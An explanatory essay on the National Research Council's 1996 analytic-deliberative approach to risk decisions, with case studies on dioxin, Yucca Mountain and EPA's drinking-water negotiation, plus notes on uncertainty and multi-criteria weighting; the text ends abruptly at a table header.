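# Combining risk analysis with public deliberation: the analytic-deliberative approach and its use for AI catastrophe risk

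## What the National Research Council proposed in 1996

The analytic-deliberative approach is a way of preparing the information people need to decide what to do about a danger. Specialists study the risk using formal methods. Officials, specialists and the people the decision will affect discuss what the studies should cover, which assumptions to make where data are lacking, and what the results mean. Study and discussion alternate, so each can change the next round of the other.

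The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) named the approach and gave the fullest account of it. The Council is the body through which the US National Academy of Sciences advises the federal government. Its committee discussed chemicals, food, radiation, exotic organisms and climate change, and believed that its principles held for a very broad range of hazards. The committee started from the dilemma that the people who must decide about a risk, and the people who would bear it, mostly cannot check the technical work themselves. The same dilemma is plain in artificial intelligence, which the committee did not list.

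### The Red Book

The committee was reacting to an earlier Council study, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which specialists call the Red Book. Congress had ordered it when agency decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances were under attack.

The Red Book divides risk assessment, the use of facts to estimate harm to health, into four steps. Hazard identification establishes whether a substance causes a particular harm. Dose-response assessment estimates how the chance of harm rises with the dose. Exposure assessment estimates how many people are exposed and how much they take in. Risk characterization combines the dose-response and exposure results into an estimate of the harm, with its uncertainty. For a workplace solvent, the results might be that it causes tumours, that breathing it at a certain level over a working lifetime adds a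 cancer risk of 1 in 1,000, that 20,000 people breathe it at that level, and that about 20 of them will get cancer as a result. Deciding what to do about those cancers is a separate activity, risk management, in which an agency weighs the estimate against costs, engineering limits and politics and chooses a rule.

In this scheme, the last step of the assessment involves "no additional scientific knowledge or concepts", although the Red Book acknowledged that combining groups that differ in sensitivity takes some judgment.

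The 1983 committee acknowledged that the earlier steps were partly a matter of policy. The largest animal study then on record used 24,000 animals and could still measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1 percent, whereas regulators often cared about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Analysts therefore fit a curve to the high-dose data and extend it to lower doses. Several curves fit the data about equally well but give very different estimates at low doses, so choosing among them is partly a policy decision. The committee wanted agencies to keep the assessment of a risk conceptually distinct from the choice of what to do about it, but it advised against putting the two in separate organisations because assessors and managers need to talk to each other.

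The idea of the closing summary lasted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated it in a 1992 memorandum and again in a 1995 policy statement, in almost the same words.

### A committee asked to translate

The 1996 committee had 17 members, from fields as different as toxicology, economics and philosophy. Harvey Fineberg of the Harvard School of Public Health chaired it, and Paul Stern was the study director. Two members, the decision analyst Warner North and the psychologist Paul Slovic, had also sat on the Red Book committee. Six federal departments and agencies and two industry bodies paid for the work.

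The first version of the committee's assignment presupposed the Red Book's sequence. It stated that decisions about risk often broke down when someone had to turn a finished assessment into "a form usable by a risk manager", or by the public. According to the assignment, too much simplification led to misuse of the science, and people stopped trusting the analysis when they were given every detail except those about their own concerns. The committee was to find a better way of translating assessments for both audiences.

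The sponsors were the first to question the scope of the study. According to the preface to *Understanding Risk*, representatives of most of the sponsoring agencies sent a detailed letter asking whether risk characterizations should cover economic factors, fairness and trade-offs between risks. They also wanted advice on how assessors and managers could communicate before and during an assessment. The Department of Energy, among others, was concerned about public participation and trust. After discussing these issues with the sponsors, the committee rewrote its task to examine how analysts define and conduct the analysis as well as how they report it.

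The book's opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, gives a historical reason for the change. Before the 1970s, much of the debate took place in Congress. By the time an agency took up a hazard, legislation had already defined the problem and the harms that would trigger action. The agency only had to establish facts, such as whether a chemical caused cancer, and a summary of those facts was about all the decision needed. Over the following two decades, agencies increasingly got vaguer jobs, such as assessing the risks to an ecosystem or dealing with a hazardous waste site, with no statute to specify which outcomes counted. Someone had to decide that, but the Red Book scheme included no step for doing so.

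### Analysis and deliberation

The committee's answer rests on a few definitions in the book's *Glossary*. Analysis is the systematic application of specific theories and methods to collect and interpret data and draw conclusions. It may be qualitative or quantitative, and it includes law, logic and social science as well as toxicology. Experts in each field judge whether an analysis is competent.

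Deliberation is "any process for communication and for raising and collectively considering issues". This broad definition covers bargaining, mediation, debate and written comment. It also covers scientific peer review, since reviewers exchange judgments about whether a method was sound and a conclusion warranted. Deliberation therefore doesn't require public participation, and experts do it routinely, usually without calling it deliberation.

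Two further terms cover the public. Affected parties are those who may gain or lose from a hazard or from a decision about it, whether or not they know it. Interested parties are those who choose to get involved. Risk characterization is then defined as a synthesis and summary of information about a hazard that meets the needs of decision makers and of both these groups. The 1983 definition also used the word "summary", but the 1996 proposal changes what goes into the summary, whom it serves and who has a say in producing it.

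The National Research Council's central claim was that analysis and deliberation form a loop, whereas the Red Book's diagram runs in one direction, from research through assessment to management. In the Council's words, "Deliberation frames analysis and analysis informs deliberation." Analysts may have more work to do after a discussion turns up an option whose effects nobody has studied, and the discussion may reopen when a study reveals a previously unrecognised side of the hazard. Analysis and deliberation both take place at every stage, from formulating the problem to writing up the result.

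Drug approval during the AIDS epidemic is a small example. Decades of experience with unacceptable side effects had made the Food and Drug Administration cautious about human trials of compounds that had not been extensively tested in animals. Activists and doctors who ran clinical trials pressed the agency to reconsider the risk. It resisted at first, then accepted that some of its usual assumptions did not hold for AIDS drugs and wrote faster protocols for certain situations.

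### The right science

The committee set five tests for a successful process. Two of them are getting the science right, which means using adequate data and sound methods, and getting the right science, which means applying those to what the people involved in the decision need to know. A team can pass the first test and fail the second if it does excellent research on a question that matters little to the decision. The argument rests mainly on two cases.

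The first concerns dioxins, long-lasting toxic pollutants from waste incinerators and other sources. EPA began reassessing their health risks in 1991 and released a draft in 1994. It cost $6 million, ran to 2,000 pages, including a 96-page risk characterization, and drew on an estimated $1 billion of research. The main dispute, which the reassessment did not settle, was over the low end of the dose-response curve. If cancer risk falls in a straight line with dose, the data imply that one form, TCDD, is among the most potent chemical carcinogens. Under another hypothesis, the same data could mean that it is much less dangerous.

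The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Dioxin Reassessment* (2001) recounts that in 1995 the board's reviewers approved the chapters on health effects and exposure but sent back those on dose-response and risk characterization. By 2001 the board thought more research was unlikely to close many of the important gaps in the foreseeable future. It told the agency to finish the document and to keep limiting emissions in the meantime. EPA published the volume on non-cancer effects in February 2012, but in January 2019 its web page still listed the cancer volume as still to come.

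The National Research Council made a different complaint, which would have applied even if the scientists had agreed. The document was likely to be used for issuing permits to industrial plants, siting incinerators, setting policy towards Vietnam veterans and cleaning up contaminated land. In each case, dioxin is one chemical among many and cancer is one harm among many. People living near a proposed incinerator might care more about whether their neighbours were unusually susceptible, or about questions that even a perfect dose-response curve could not answer, such as whether it was fair to add another toxic site to a district that already had several, or what would happen to the value of their houses.

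This case supports the committee's criticism more than its proposed remedy. EPA did consult people. The National Academies' *Health Risks from Dioxin and Related Compounds* (2006) records that the agency held open meetings in 1991 and 1992, took public comments on its plans and convened peer-review workshops in the two years before the draft appeared. It seems fair to reply, in the committee's defense, that commenting on a plan to reassess dioxin is very different from deciding whether dioxin and cancer were the right subject. But a good part of the dispute was about biology, and involving different people would not have supplied the missing data.

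Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, fits the diagnosis better. Since the 1950s, national policy had been to bury high-level waste from nuclear power stations permanently, deep underground, and by 1996 Yucca Mountain was the only site under consideration. The government had spent billions of dollars studying how radioactive material might leak from proposed repositories. These studies persuaded many technical specialists that the site was potentially acceptable, but most Nevadans remained unconvinced.

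The studies dealt with whether the mountain would hold the waste. Opponents asked why it should be buried now, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had judged surface storage acceptably safe well into the twenty-first century. Nobody had fully compared the costs and risks of waiting some decades with those of a permanent repository. Opponents also asked why the repository should be in Nevada, which had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nation's nuclear testing site. The leakage studies could not answer either question, however good they were. The committee said only that some of the objections "probably" came from disagreement about what the decision was. Some Nevadans would surely have opposed the repository after any analysis, and a better-framed study would have shown more clearly what they were opposing but might not have changed their minds.

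### Why outsiders should take part

The committee gave three reasons for broad participation, using a classification published by the political scientist Daniel Fiorino in 1990. The normative reason is that government should have the consent of the governed, and that citizens have a right to take a meaningful part in public decisions and to know the basis for them. The substantive reason is that participation improves the knowledge used in decisions, because specialists and officials do not have all of it. Local people may know facts about a place that make an analyst's assumptions more realistic, or raise factual questions that no scientist has studied. The instrumental reason is that people who have taken part may trust the result more and oppose it less.

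These three reasons can call for different kinds of participation. An agency that wants only local knowledge could interview a dozen well-chosen residents and involve them no further. One that wants only acceptance could run a good publicity campaign. The normative reason would still call for including people who added no new facts and never stopped objecting. The committee relied on all three reasons without ranking them, so an agency could claim to follow its advice while pursuing any one.

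Thomas Webler, who had worked for the committee as a consultant, wrote in *Beyond Science* (1998) that the committee's book "does not provide anything new" to the debate over why lay people should be involved. The novelty was more that the committee wanted participants to help understand the risk, well before anyone chose what to do about it.

The National Research Council also made the stronger claim that science alone can never be an adequate basis for a risk decision. Proposals to tie public decisions to standard risk calculations were circulating at the time, and the council wanted to show why that could not work. It gave the example of a 30 percent lifetime cancer risk to one person and a 15 percent risk to each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, so the two are equal by that measure. Someone may still think it worse to concentrate the risk on one person,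 and no further measurement can prove them wrong. Nor can measurement settle whether one more wetland matters more than ten jobs, or ten thousand. Researchers can find out which trade-offs citizens prefer, but they have no special authority to make those trade-offs themselves.

Values also enter the analysis earlier and less visibly. Standard statistical tests start from the assumption that an activity has no effect until the data show one, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. The committee still saw some use in separating the understanding of a risk from action on it, for instance to shield scientists from political pressure. But it rejected a rigid separation as a way to organise the work, and critics who fear mixing facts and values disagree with it on this point.

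### How this differs from a public hearing

Most agencies already consulted the public, but they usually invited comments only after completing the risk characterization and making most of the decision. The chapter *Deliberation* calls this pattern "decide, announce, defend", and people understandably resented it.

In the committee's version, deliberation starts before the agency has a proposal, while it is still possible to change what the analysts study. Experts take part throughout, because the aim is to understand the risk and lay people meeting alone cannot do that. The closing chapter, *Principles for Risk Characterization*, describes a symposium in which risk experts, officials and the interested and affected parties are "equally valid contributors", whereas at a hearing citizens speak and officials listen. Much of this deliberation can take place in an agency's ordinary working meetings,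 without a public event.

The National Research Council asked agencies to change their default and presume that the affected parties will be involved at each step. Anyone who wants to restrict participation should have to justify it. The committee did not want everyone consulted about everything, however. Routine permits can follow a standard procedure if the affected parties helped design it and the agency reviews it from time to time. Representatives can stand in for large groups, and some groups will need money for travel or technical help to take part on reasonable terms.

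The National Research Council acknowledged that the evidence for its advice was thin. It wrote that there was "little systematic knowledge about what works in public participation" because agencies that had tried deliberation had rarely reported the results. The council relied largely on case histories, scholars' reviews of them, and the firsthand observations of committee members and others in the field.

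## How deliberation frames the analysis

Someone has to decide what a risk model is for before anyone builds it. In the 1996 scheme, an agency diagnoses the decision it faces, defines the problem with others, chooses who will take part, and picks the options and possible harms to study. These tasks overlap, and the committee expected agencies to revisit them as they learned more.

### Diagnosing the decision

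A diagnosis is an agency's first estimate of what kind of hazard it faces, who will use the risk characterization, and what information they will need. *Implementing the New Approach*, the chapter on practicalities in the National Academies' 1996 book, notes that agencies often make a diagnosis without saying so, simply by applying an existing routine. It recommends that they make it openly, in eight steps. Staff begin with the hazard and the state of knowledge about it. They set out what the law requires, what purpose the decision serves, whom it will affect and how those people may react, how much time and money the agency has, and which parts of the organisation must cooperate. They then draft a process, with its participants, timetable and rules for finishing, and go over it with the scientists and managers.

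For these steps, staff ask whether the hazard falls more heavily on one race, sex or income group, and whether the people at greatest risk can speak for themselves or are infants or not yet born. They also ask how far experts disagree and whether further study would narrow the disagreement at a reasonable cost. To decide which harms matter, they ask which ones the risk characterization must cover before people will accept it as thorough. They also look for signs of coming conflict, such as public distrust of the agency, a similar decision that recently caused trouble, or a clear divide between those who would gain and those who would not.

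The committee doubted that anyone could sort risk decisions into a few types and give each a standard procedure. It nevertheless described five kinds that come up often. Unique and wide-impact decisions happen once and affect much of the country or last a very long time. Yucca Mountain is the model case. These decisions often need extensive analysis and broad participation at every step. Routine and narrow-impact decisions, such as permits for small discharges or the acceptance of blood donors, are made thousands of times a year. For these, the committee suggested a standard procedure that affected parties help to design and a way to appeal individual results. Repeated and wide-impact decisions, such as where to put power plants, raise predictable issues but can still provoke serious conflict. An agency can make parts of the process routine and adapt the rest.

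The remaining kinds do not lead directly to a decision about a particular hazard. A generic hazard characterization, such as the dioxin reassessment, supplies information for many later decisions. A policy for risk analysis settles a method, such as which dose-response curve to use. Here the National Academies committee saw a problem with recruiting participants. The makers of a chemical can be relied on to take part, but community groups may lack the money or expertise, or may not realise that the outcome will affect them. This seems a serious weakness, because the choice of curve can change the results of many permit decisions and is made long before any neighbour hears of a permit.

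Diagnosis goes wrong when officials treat it as final. The National Research Council warned that officials who wrongly judge a decision to be routine may create ill will and find it harder to recruit participants later.

In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (2006), Klinke and Renn attempted the classification of risks that the committee had thought premature ten years earlier. They sorted risks chiefly by what makes them hard to judge. A risk is complex when its causes and effects are difficult to trace. This leads to disputes about facts, which agency staff and outside experts can handle. A risk is uncertain when not enough is known about it. Industry and the groups directly affected then join the experts to weigh the dangers of too much caution against those of too little. A risk is ambiguous when people interpret the same findings differently or disagree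 about what is worth protecting, and representatives of the wider public then take part too.

Klinke and Renn also used six risk classes, named after figures in Greek myth, and matched them to three strategies:

| Strategy | Class | Typical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific risk assessment | Damocles | A possible catastrophe with a low probability, such as a dam failure |
| | Cyclops | Known damage but unknown probability, such as an earthquake |
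| Precaution | Pythia | Both damage and probability unknown |
| | Pandora | Pollution that spreads widely and persists |
| Public discussion | Cassandra | Serious and likely harm that people neglect because it is far off |
| | Medusa | A risk that experts think small but many people fear |

This scheme gives an official more guidance than the committee's five categories, which help in judging how much process a decision may need but not so much what kind. Much then depends on who classifies the risk. An official who saw Yucca Mountain as merely complex would have convened geologists, but many Nevadans objected that the geology was beside the point. The 1996 committee guarded against this by presuming broad participation from the start, whereas under Klinke and Renn's scheme somebody must first recognise that a risk is ambiguous.

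### Formulating the problem

Deliberation at this step starts with rival descriptions of what is wrong and should end with a question that the participants agree is worth answering. The National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* gives a simple example. People can describe a local waste problem as too much waste, too little recycling or too little disposal capacity. Waste haulers usually prefer to work on disposal capacity.

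California's campaign against the Mediterranean fruit fly shows how the way a problem is formulated can narrow the research. In the early 1990s, analysts argued about how dangerous it was to residents to spray the insecticide malathion, including whether people would really stay indoors when told to. According to the National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, this debate assumed that the flies had recently arrived on infested fruit and that spraying would eradicate them. Critics argued that the flies were already breeding in the state. If so, spraying could not get rid of them, and the useful comparison was between chemical and biological control. The critics added that the state had an interest in treating the flies as new arrivals, because spraying was a cheap way to reassure buyers of its produce.

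Chester, Pennsylvania, was a largely low-income, African American city of about 40,000 people with two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several other hazardous sites. When a company wanted to add a soil decontamination plant, the state proposed to estimate the extra health risk from that plant alone. Community representatives replied that the city already had more than its share of hazards. EPA's regional office agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole, including how the hazards interacted and how Chester compared with richer places nearby. Those studies could show how unequal the burden was, but not how much inequality is acceptable, because that is not a purely factual question.

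The National Academies committee found that agencies often left out fairness, pollution prevention and people's rights. Fluoridation of drinking water, for example, raises a question of rights. Advocates present it as a safe, cheap way to improve dental health, while some opponents object that nobody should have to consume a chemical in their tap water, whatever its benefits.

### Choosing who takes part

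To draw up a list of participants, an agency needs some early analysis of who is exposed and who stands to lose money. The National Research Council added several questions that such analysis might miss, including who has asked to take part in similar decisions before, who may be affected without knowing it, and who would have good reason to be angry if left out.

Each way of choosing participants has a flaw. If an agency holds an open meeting, it will mostly hear from groups that are already organised. If it appoints representatives, someone must decide who speaks for people with no organisation. A random sample may include nobody from a small group that bears most of the risk, and those selected will differ in how much time and interest they have. One European method combined these approaches by having organised groups raise the issues, experts estimate the effects, and randomly chosen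 citizens deliberate on the decision.

Participants do not always have to attend in person. In a project on the future of the Everglades, social scientists who had worked with local groups represented those groups' concerns. The National Research Council thought this could be enough to formulate a problem, but not when the affected people know something that nobody else does. Officials planning a study of a pesticide, for instance, should almost certainly consult farm workers, who know how it is applied in practice.

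In all these choices, the committee's rule puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to restrict participation. An agency could meet that burden by showing that a broad group had already debated the routine it was now following. Statutory authority over the final decision would not be enough, because an agency keeps that authority when it listens to people. The committee adopted the rule because agencies had more often erred by involving too few people than too many. But the National Research Council also left agencies to settle disputes about the process unless they appoint an oversight body. The rule is therefore weaker than it sounds, because an agency would often be judging its own reasons for keeping people out.

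### Choosing options and outcomes

Once the participants have a question, they need a list of actions to compare and a list of consequences to study. Agencies often make both too short. In the 1970s, analysts compared the risks of coal and nuclear power without considering slower growth in electricity demand. Agencies also tend to study a few severe harms, such as cancer, assuming that protecting people from these will also protect them from everything else. The National Academies committee thought this assumption was less plausible the further the concerns were from physical illness.

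Its example was an accident in Brazil in 1987, when two men looking for scrap metal opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and about 50 needed treatment for contamination. The cleanup cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of the state's farm produce fell by half. Sales of its manufactured goods also fell, although they could not plausibly have been contaminated. A study confined to health would have described a local tragedy and missed these economic losses.

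A list of possible effects can also be too long to study in full. In *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, the National Academies committee imagined a state considering whether to make owners of wells with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, install removal equipment before selling their property. The rule could affect health, house prices, installers' safety and how fairly the costs are shared. A quick analysis can show which effects are likely to be large, and discussion can identify effects the analysts had not considered. For example, farmers might ask about their animals. The state would use both to decide which effects to study in full.

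### The drinking water negotiation

EPA used all these steps when it tried to regulate disinfectant by-products. Water suppliers add chlorine to kill microbes, but chlorine also reacts with natural organic matter in the water, and some of the resulting compounds cause cancer. The law required EPA to set standards, and a legal settlement committed it to proposing a rule, although EPA considered the data inadequate. Water suppliers and environmentalists were also about to fight over the renewal of the Safe Drinking Water Act. In 1992 EPA turned to regulatory negotiation, in which representatives of the main interests draft a proposed rule with the agency.

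The National Academies' *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization*, an appendix to the 1996 book, describes the preparations. A firm hired by EPA conducted more than 40 interviews to find out who had a stake and whether they would negotiate in good faith. EPA proposed 17 negotiators and added one after public review. Makers of chlorine and treatment equipment also wanted to be negotiators. They had useful knowledge and a strong commitment to chlorine, and as a compromise they joined the technical advisory committee instead. EPA supplied three experts to help negotiators whose organisations could not provide their own.

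The negotiators soon disagreed about the problem. EPA had presented it as a trade-off between two risks. Using less chlorine would mean fewer by-products but perhaps more microbes, and other disinfectants might have unknown dangers. EPA proposed a maximum level for each by-product or group of by-products. Some negotiators wanted to remove the organic matter before disinfection, by filtering the water or protecting the land it drained from, which would largely eliminate the trade-off. Others thought the evidence justified only slight changes until scientists knew more.

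They left this argument unsettled but agreed that a good rule would have to, among other things, protect health, treat communities fairly, remain affordable and be explainable to the public. The law also limited their choices, because it required a maximum level for any contaminant that suppliers could feasibly measure.

The technical advisory committee took its direction from the negotiators. It organised a workshop at which 23 specialists presented the range of scientific opinion. After the first session, the negotiators asfor a comparison of treatment methods, and three weeks later the advisers returned with 31 treatment scenarios, ten of them fully evaluated. After seeing the cost per household, the negotiators asked for the national cost. The advisers replied that nobody could calculate it without better data on untreated water across the country.

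The same gap made it hard to judge whether a rule was fair. If every supplier must remove the same 99.99 percent of viruses, a town whose source contains 10,000 viruses in a given volume is left with one, while a town whose source contains 10 million is left with 1,000. The negotiators therefore needed to know how much sources varied. They had turned fairness, a value, into a question for analysis, which is what the 1996 committee meant by deliberation framing the work.

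The new evidence suggested that protecting watersheds would help but would not be enough. After eight meetings, two more than planned, the group had the outline of three rules. One set maximum levels for by-products, and another strengthened the treatment of surface water. The third required large suppliers to collect the missing data, and the National Academies committee considered this rule the breakthrough that made agreement possible. The limits on by-products would come in two stages, with the second depending on the data. Negotiators who favoured strict rules insisted on provisional second-stage limits low enough to bring everyone back to negotiate.

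By then one negotiator, who represented small, mostly rural suppliers, had left. These suppliers had never accepted that a by-products rule was necessary, and he decided that they would do better in Congress. In 1994 the Senate passed amendments that would have eased the burden on them. Elsewhere in the 1996 book, the committee cited this as a case in which politics had overturned a deliberative result. The book's appendix supports a milder conclusion, because the bill failed for unrelated reasons and, by early 1996, the small suppliers had neither commented on the proposed rules nor challenged them in court.

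The agreement largely held. EPA (1994) published the by-products proposal in July and took written comments until the end of December. Congress endorsed the staged approach in 1996. In 1997 EPA published new data and a second advisory committee's recommendations, and in December 1998 it issued the first-stage rule. The case summary *How pure must our water be to be safe to drink?* gives the limits as 80 parts per billion for trihalomethanes, a group that includes chloroform, and 60 for haloacetic acids. The chlorine industry, which had been kept off the negotiating committee in 1992, sued over EPA's separate, unenforceable goal of zero.

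The same interest groups returned for the second stage in 1999, as the strict negotiators had hoped. An industry bulletin, *C3 Stage2 DBP Rule*, reported that after a study of data from 300 large water systems and 120 surveys of small ones, the new agreement kept the limits at 80 and 60 instead of adopting the provisional 40 and 30. The law required a final rule by May 2002, but according to *Chlorine and the Disinfection Byproducts Rule*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, EPA did not finish it until January 2006, more than 13 years after the first meeting.

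### An incinerator and a ranking

The risk assessment for a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, came too late and covered too little. Planning for the plant, beside the Ohio River, began in 1980, and the main construction ended in 1992. Some air pollution studies dated from the planning years, but EPA began its formal risk assessment only in 1992. Test burns started at the end of that year. Supporters of incineration argued that only a working plant could supply realistic emissions figures. Opponents replied that nobody would refuse a permit to a plant that already existed, so they saw the burns as proof that the decision had been made.

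EPA first estimated the cancer risk from routine emissions and later added accidents, breakdowns and ecological damage. Draft results put a nearby resident's cancer risk below one in a million. Residents and activists had asked about other things, such as the pollution people were already exposed to from other plants and the effect on the African American neighbourhood closest to the site. The city's board of health wanted measurements of air, soil and crops more than calculations. Some residents suspected scientists of fudging the data. A broader study could have answered several of these questions, but it would not have satisfied everyone. The National Academies committee recognised that some critics opposed incineration altogether and were using technical questions to argue a case that the process did not let them make directly.

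California tried much harder to broaden its analysis. The California Comparative Risk Project aimed to rank environmental problems so that the state could set priorities. In the original design, three technical committees would separately rank risks to health, ecosystems and social welfare, and a two-day symposium would combine their lists. Critics objected that the rankings would contain policy judgments, and that an estimate for the whole population would hide who bore the risk. The state environmental agency then created an environmental justice committee and let the groups exchange ideas throughout, and equity became one of the criteria for ranking effects on health and welfare. Each technical committee reached a surprising level of agreement, given how varied its members were.

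But the project also counted effects such as loss of "peace of mind", and an advisory committee declined to merge the three rankings, partly because some members thought the welfare ranking was unscientific. Trade organisations complained to the press and the governor's office. It was an election year, and the governor distanced himself from the report. The state released it without publicity and apparently never used the rankings, even though volunteers had worked out compromises with their usual opponents.

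### Cost, confusion and delay

The committee anticipated the objection that this approach would be impractical. Studying more kinds of harm costs money and may require an agency to hire new experts. People without technical training may slow technical discussions or raise irrelevant concerns. People who benefit from delay can keep calling for more studies.

The committee responded to concerns about cost by arguing that most decisions need little or no extra work, and that in major disputes a bad start costs more than the extra work would. Groups whose concerns the analysts have ignored often attack the technical quality of the analysis, in court if necessary, and the agency then pays to defend or repeat it. To reduce confusion, the committee suggested educating participants or finding technically trained people whom they trust to represent them. It conceded that broader participation would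 sometimes lead to tactical delay, and that agencies would have to experiment with safeguards. But it argued that excluding people also causes delay, and that a deliberating group could judge a request for more study more efficiently than a court.

The cases support some of these answers better than others. The drinking water negotiation is good evidence about confusion, because people with opposed interests asked better questions as it went on, with patient technical help. The evidence on cost and delay is less clear. EPA had expected a court challenge to whatever it proposed, and the negotiation produced a rule that nearly all the parties could accept, along with several million dollars for research. But it took years and did not prevent a lawsuit, and nobody knows how long the ordinary procedure would have taken.

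In East Liverpool, a narrow, late assessment was expensive and still persuaded few people, but the case can't show that an early, broad one would have done better. The California case counts against the committee's hopes because the agency widened the analysis when critics asked it to, and the added concerns gave opponents their best argument for rejecting the result. The committee chose its cases mainly because published accounts were hard to find, and it didn't claim they were a fair test.

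The National Academies committee suggested two ways governments might address problems like California's. They could declare in advance that the results of certain deliberations would bind their agencies, or they could keep the deliberating group in place to advise on the decision and monitor its effects. The committee had not studied the pros and cons of either option. A binding promise would make it harder for the losing side to bypass the process, but it would also give them a much stronger reason to fight over who gets to take part.

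## How analysis informs deliberation

Once participants have settled on a question, analysts estimate what could go wrong under each option, how likely and how bad it would be, and how reliable their estimates are. A group that skips this work can agree to something impossible. In 1989 the US government negotiated a deal to clean up the Hanford nuclear weapons site in Washington State by 2018, a deadline chosen because thirty years "seemed like a reasonable length of time". One milestone was to remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from the groundwater. According to *Analysis*, the chapter on technical methods in the National Academies' 1996 book, no technology could yet do this.

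Analysis can also reveal a problem that nobody was discussing. In 1974 the chemists Rowland and Molina worked out from reactions in the upper atmosphere that chlorofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, would deplete the ozone layer.

Analysts have to decide how much detail to put into a model. A simple model may leave out something important, while a detailed one needs many more guesses and can become too complicated for its builders to follow. The committee described a compromise in which analysts set rough bounds on the risk with a simple model, then add detail where the first results show it is needed. Participants also have to be able to follow the model. Otherwise specialists can use it to steer them, or will look as if they are doing so.

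### Kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an engineer estimates that a river has a 1-in-100 chance of overflowing its levee in any given year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one flood would be about 26 percent. Even if the estimate is exactly right, no amount of research could tell us which year a flood will come. Specialists call this inherent randomness aleatory uncertainty.

The figure may also be wrong, perhaps because the river's flow records are short or have gaps. This is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, and better records would reduce it. Finally, hydrologists may disagree about the model. If land use in the river basin has changed, or the climate is changing, past floods may be a poor guide to future ones, and more records of past floods won't resolve the disagreement. The dispute over the low end of the dioxin curve was also largely about the model.

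These differences matter to the people deliberating because each calls for a different response. A town can deal with randomness by raising the levee or buying insurance, and with lack of knowledge by paying for better data. When experts disagree about the model, the town can check whether it would prefer the same option under each one. If the town is given only an estimate with a single range around it, it can't tell which of these problems it has.

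Where data are scarce, the probabilities come from experts' opinions, which have known biases. The National Academies committee cited an experiment in which the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes. They told one group that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year and another that motor accidents killed 50,000. The second group gave higher estimates for every other cause. Experts are prone to such errors too, and many are overconfident in their answers to hard technical questions.

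An uncertainty range cannot account for a danger that nobody has thought of. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, came from a surprising combination of improbable events. The committee considered this kind of ignorance the most worrying because analysts who are unaware of a gap in their knowledge will make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

### Value judgments inside the estimates

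Whether American coal mining became safer between 1950 and 1970 depends on the measure. Accidental deaths fell sharply per million tons of coal but rose slightly per thousand miners, because each miner was producing more coal. A government that needs a certain amount of coal might reasonably prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second.

Other ways of counting deaths involve similar choices. Measuring lost years of life gives more weight to the deaths of young people. A simple count treats all deaths as equal, which the National Academies committee pointed out is also a judgment. It counts the death of a motorcyclist and the death of the pedestrian he hits as equally bad, although only the motorcyclist chose the risk.

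Analysts also rely on default assumptions where they lack information. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, British scientists told sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, that their lambs would be exposed to radioactive caesium for only a few weeks. They had assumed the soil would quickly trap the caesium, as the clay soils of southern England do. Cumbria's acidic, peaty soils did not, and the exposure lasted much longer. Officials also advised the farmers to keep their lambs out of the valleys, which was impossible on unfenced land. These were mistakes of fact, and the farmers could have corrected at least the second.

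Some defaults are harder to correct because they involve a choice about whom to protect. The safety standard for Alar, a chemical used on apples, assumed a 70-kilogram man. The 1989 controversy over Alar was about children, who drink more apple juice than adults.

A default can also determine who bears the burden of proof. Regulators treated the sweetener saccharin as a cancer risk to people because it caused bladder tumours in rats, so its defenders had to show that people respond differently. Twenty years of further research suggested that they might. If regulators had presumed saccharin safe until someone found cancers in people, they would have avoided a false alarm, but the same rule would have been disastrous if applied to a chemical that did cause cancer in people. Evidence can show how often each rule goes wrong, but not how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one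 carcinogen.

Engineers and health officials often handle uncertainty by adding a margin of safety. Critics would rather have analysts report their best estimate and its uncertainty, and let decision-makers choose the margin. The National Academies committee considered both approaches to be value choices.

Even the wording of a result can affect the decision. In one experiment, researchers asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 68 percent of surgery patients survive the first year and others that 32 percent die, with matching figures for radiation. Of those who saw death rates, 44 percent chose radiation, compared with 18 percent of those who saw survival rates. The effect was as strong among doctors. No wording is neutral, though an analyst can present both versions.

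The committee advised agencies to identify which of these judgments were likely to cause disputes and have participants discuss only those, because debating every one would make the work endless.

### Scores and weights

Participants often have to compare options that are good in different ways. Multiattribute utility analysis, also called multi-criteria decision analysis, does this by giving each option a total score. In its simplest form the rule is:

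V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here *a* is an option and vᵢ(a) is its score on criterion *i*, usually from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best. The weight wᵢ is how much that criterion counts, and the weights add up to 1. Specialists supply the scores, because those depend mostly on facts, and participants supply the weights.

The weights given to two objectives set the exchange rate between them. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. If safety has a weight of 0.6 and cost has a weight of 0.3, one extra point on safety makes up for losing two points on cost.

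This is why "how important is safety?" is a bad question. Suppose a 100-point safety scale runs from ten deaths a year to none, so that each point is worth a tenth of a death. If the options differ by at most one death and the analyst redraws the scale to fit, each point is worth a hundredth of a death, and the weight on safety relative to cost should fall to a tenth of what it was. Someone asked how important safety is would probably give the same answer both times. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if the cars they are considering are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice.

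The usual remedy is swing weighting. The facilitator states the worst and best outcomes on each criterion and asks which swing from worst to best matters most. That criterion gets 100 points, and participants score the other swings relative to it. If safety gets 100, cost 50 and fairness 17, dividing each by the total of 167 gives weights of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The table shows two options and two groups of participants who accept the same scores but weight them differently.

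| | Safety | Cost | Fairness | Total for A | Total for B |
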